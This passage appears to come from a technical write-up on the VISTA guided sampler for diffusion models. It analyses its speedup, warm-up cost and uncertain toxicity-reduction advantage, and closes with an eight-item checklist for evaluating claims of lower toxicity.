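With 15 guided steps, VISTA was 5.35 times as fast as the full sampler and almost as effective. Both used the same number of diffusion-model passes, so the full sampler must have spent at least 81% of its time on scoring, gradients and resampling. The speedup is much smaller when scoring is fast. For images of handwritten digits with the base model as proposal, guiding six steps instead of 100 reduced the time only from 1.61 to 1.47 seconds.

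Evenly spaced steps achieve most of the saving and need no preparation. VISTA's three warm-up runs took 639.6 seconds in the text experiment. Their output is usable, but with 15 guided steps VISTA would still need about 75 further runs to match even spacing in total time. Its advantage in quality is also uncertain. If the reported spread is the standard deviation over the 30 runs, the gap between 0.99 and 0.94 is about 1.4 standard errors.

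VISTA's schedule can omit the last step, but an implementation that needs the exact target should still weight the finished texts by their real scores, which takes only one classifier call per particle. The experiment also does not show which steps matter most for lowering toxicity.

### A checklist for claims of lower toxicity

1. How often did the unsteered model write toxic text on the same prompts?
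2. Did the comparison include rejection sampling, best-of-N and several guided texts at equal cost, counting classifier calls?
3. Did one fixed version of a classifier score all the texts, and was it independent of the steering classifier and its training data?
4. Did people read a blind sample that included the texts with the highest φ?
5. Did the share of severe cases fall, or only the mean score?
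6. Did harmless dialect and mentions of minority groups survive the steering?
7. Were fluency and variety close to those of acceptable texts from the base model?
8. Did the result hold at several target strengths and in repeated runs?
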